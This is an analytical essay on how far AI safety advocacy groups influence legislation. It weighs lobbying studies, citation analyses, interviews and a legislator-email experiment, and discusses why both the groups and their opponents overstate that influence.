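In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly selected issues in Washington and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. The side with more resources was only slightly more likely to succeed, and on most issues policy did not change at all over four years. The researchers' explanation is that existing policy already reflects earlier contests between the same interests. This is discouraging for AI safety groups, because they usually want new laws and their opponents usually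 only need to block them.

Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of influence. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang analysed the references in a very large collection of documents from congressional committees and think tanks. They found that committees cited research more often when Democrats controlled them. A group's citation count could therefore rise simply because the House changed hands. An aide may also cite a paper to support a decision the legislator has already made.

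Interviews can reveal contacts that leave no public record. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen described companies influencing which problems governments discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. These are the opinions of a small group, and the study focused on industry influence, so it cannot show whether the safety groups had less influence.

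In one experiment, Schiff and Schiff worked with The Future Society, a non-profit think tank that studies AI policy, to email more than 7,000 American state legislators. They randomly varied whether the message offered a story, expert information or neither. Stories and expert information both led more legislators to open the material, and stories worked at least as well as expert information. The experiment measured interest rather than votes, but random assignment makes it the strongest evidence here that an outside group can affect what legislators pay attention to.

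### Why both sides exaggerate

Groups have to persuade funders that their work matters, and a report that says a bill would probably have passed anyway will rarely impress a donor. Few people check groups' claims of influence, and legislators have little reason to contradict them. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Peters thanked people in civil society whose support the bill needed.

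Fathom's accounts of its own role show how imprecise such claims can be. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes two years spent developing and testing its model of licensed auditors. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom claims to have developed it with colleagues a decade ago. Both could be true if the idea is much older than the testing. But a funder deciding whether to pay for more of this work would need to know which part of it reached the drafters and when.

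Thezvi, who sympathises with the movement, writes that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* convinced Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, of the risk of extinction. In September Casar agreed to sponsor the House version of a bill by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI. Thezvi's claim is specific, which makes it easier to check, but it would be stronger if it came from Casar. Thezvi also quotes Nate Soares, one of the book's authors, who said he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. That month Soares went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came in with questions. He had been making the same argument for years, so the larger audience probably owed more to recent events than to a better argument.

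Opponents also have reasons to exaggerate the groups' influence. A powerful hidden network is a more useful enemy than a few non-profits with an unpopular request, and blaming one lets opponents explain a defeat without conceding that voters or colleagues disagreed with them. The Stanford Review lists donors and employers that the groups share. Even if these ties proved that the groups had planned together, they would not show that the plan changed a decision. The groups' exaggeration and their opponents' also reinforce each other, because an opponent can quote a group's boast to its donors as an admission of influence.

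Some influence stays hidden, however, so discounting every claim of influence would also be a mistake. In 2023, RAND's Jeff Alstott privately circulated a licensing proposal. An aide who used it would have had little reason to say so, and a researcher looking only at public documents would have missed its influence.

The groups' failures are the best evidence that both stories overstate their influence. Advocates did not get the pause they asked for in 2023, Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Congress has had bills since 2024 to make the testing office permanent but has passed none of them. A network as powerful as its opponents describe should have won at least one of those contests, and a group that reports its successes to donors should also report its defeats.
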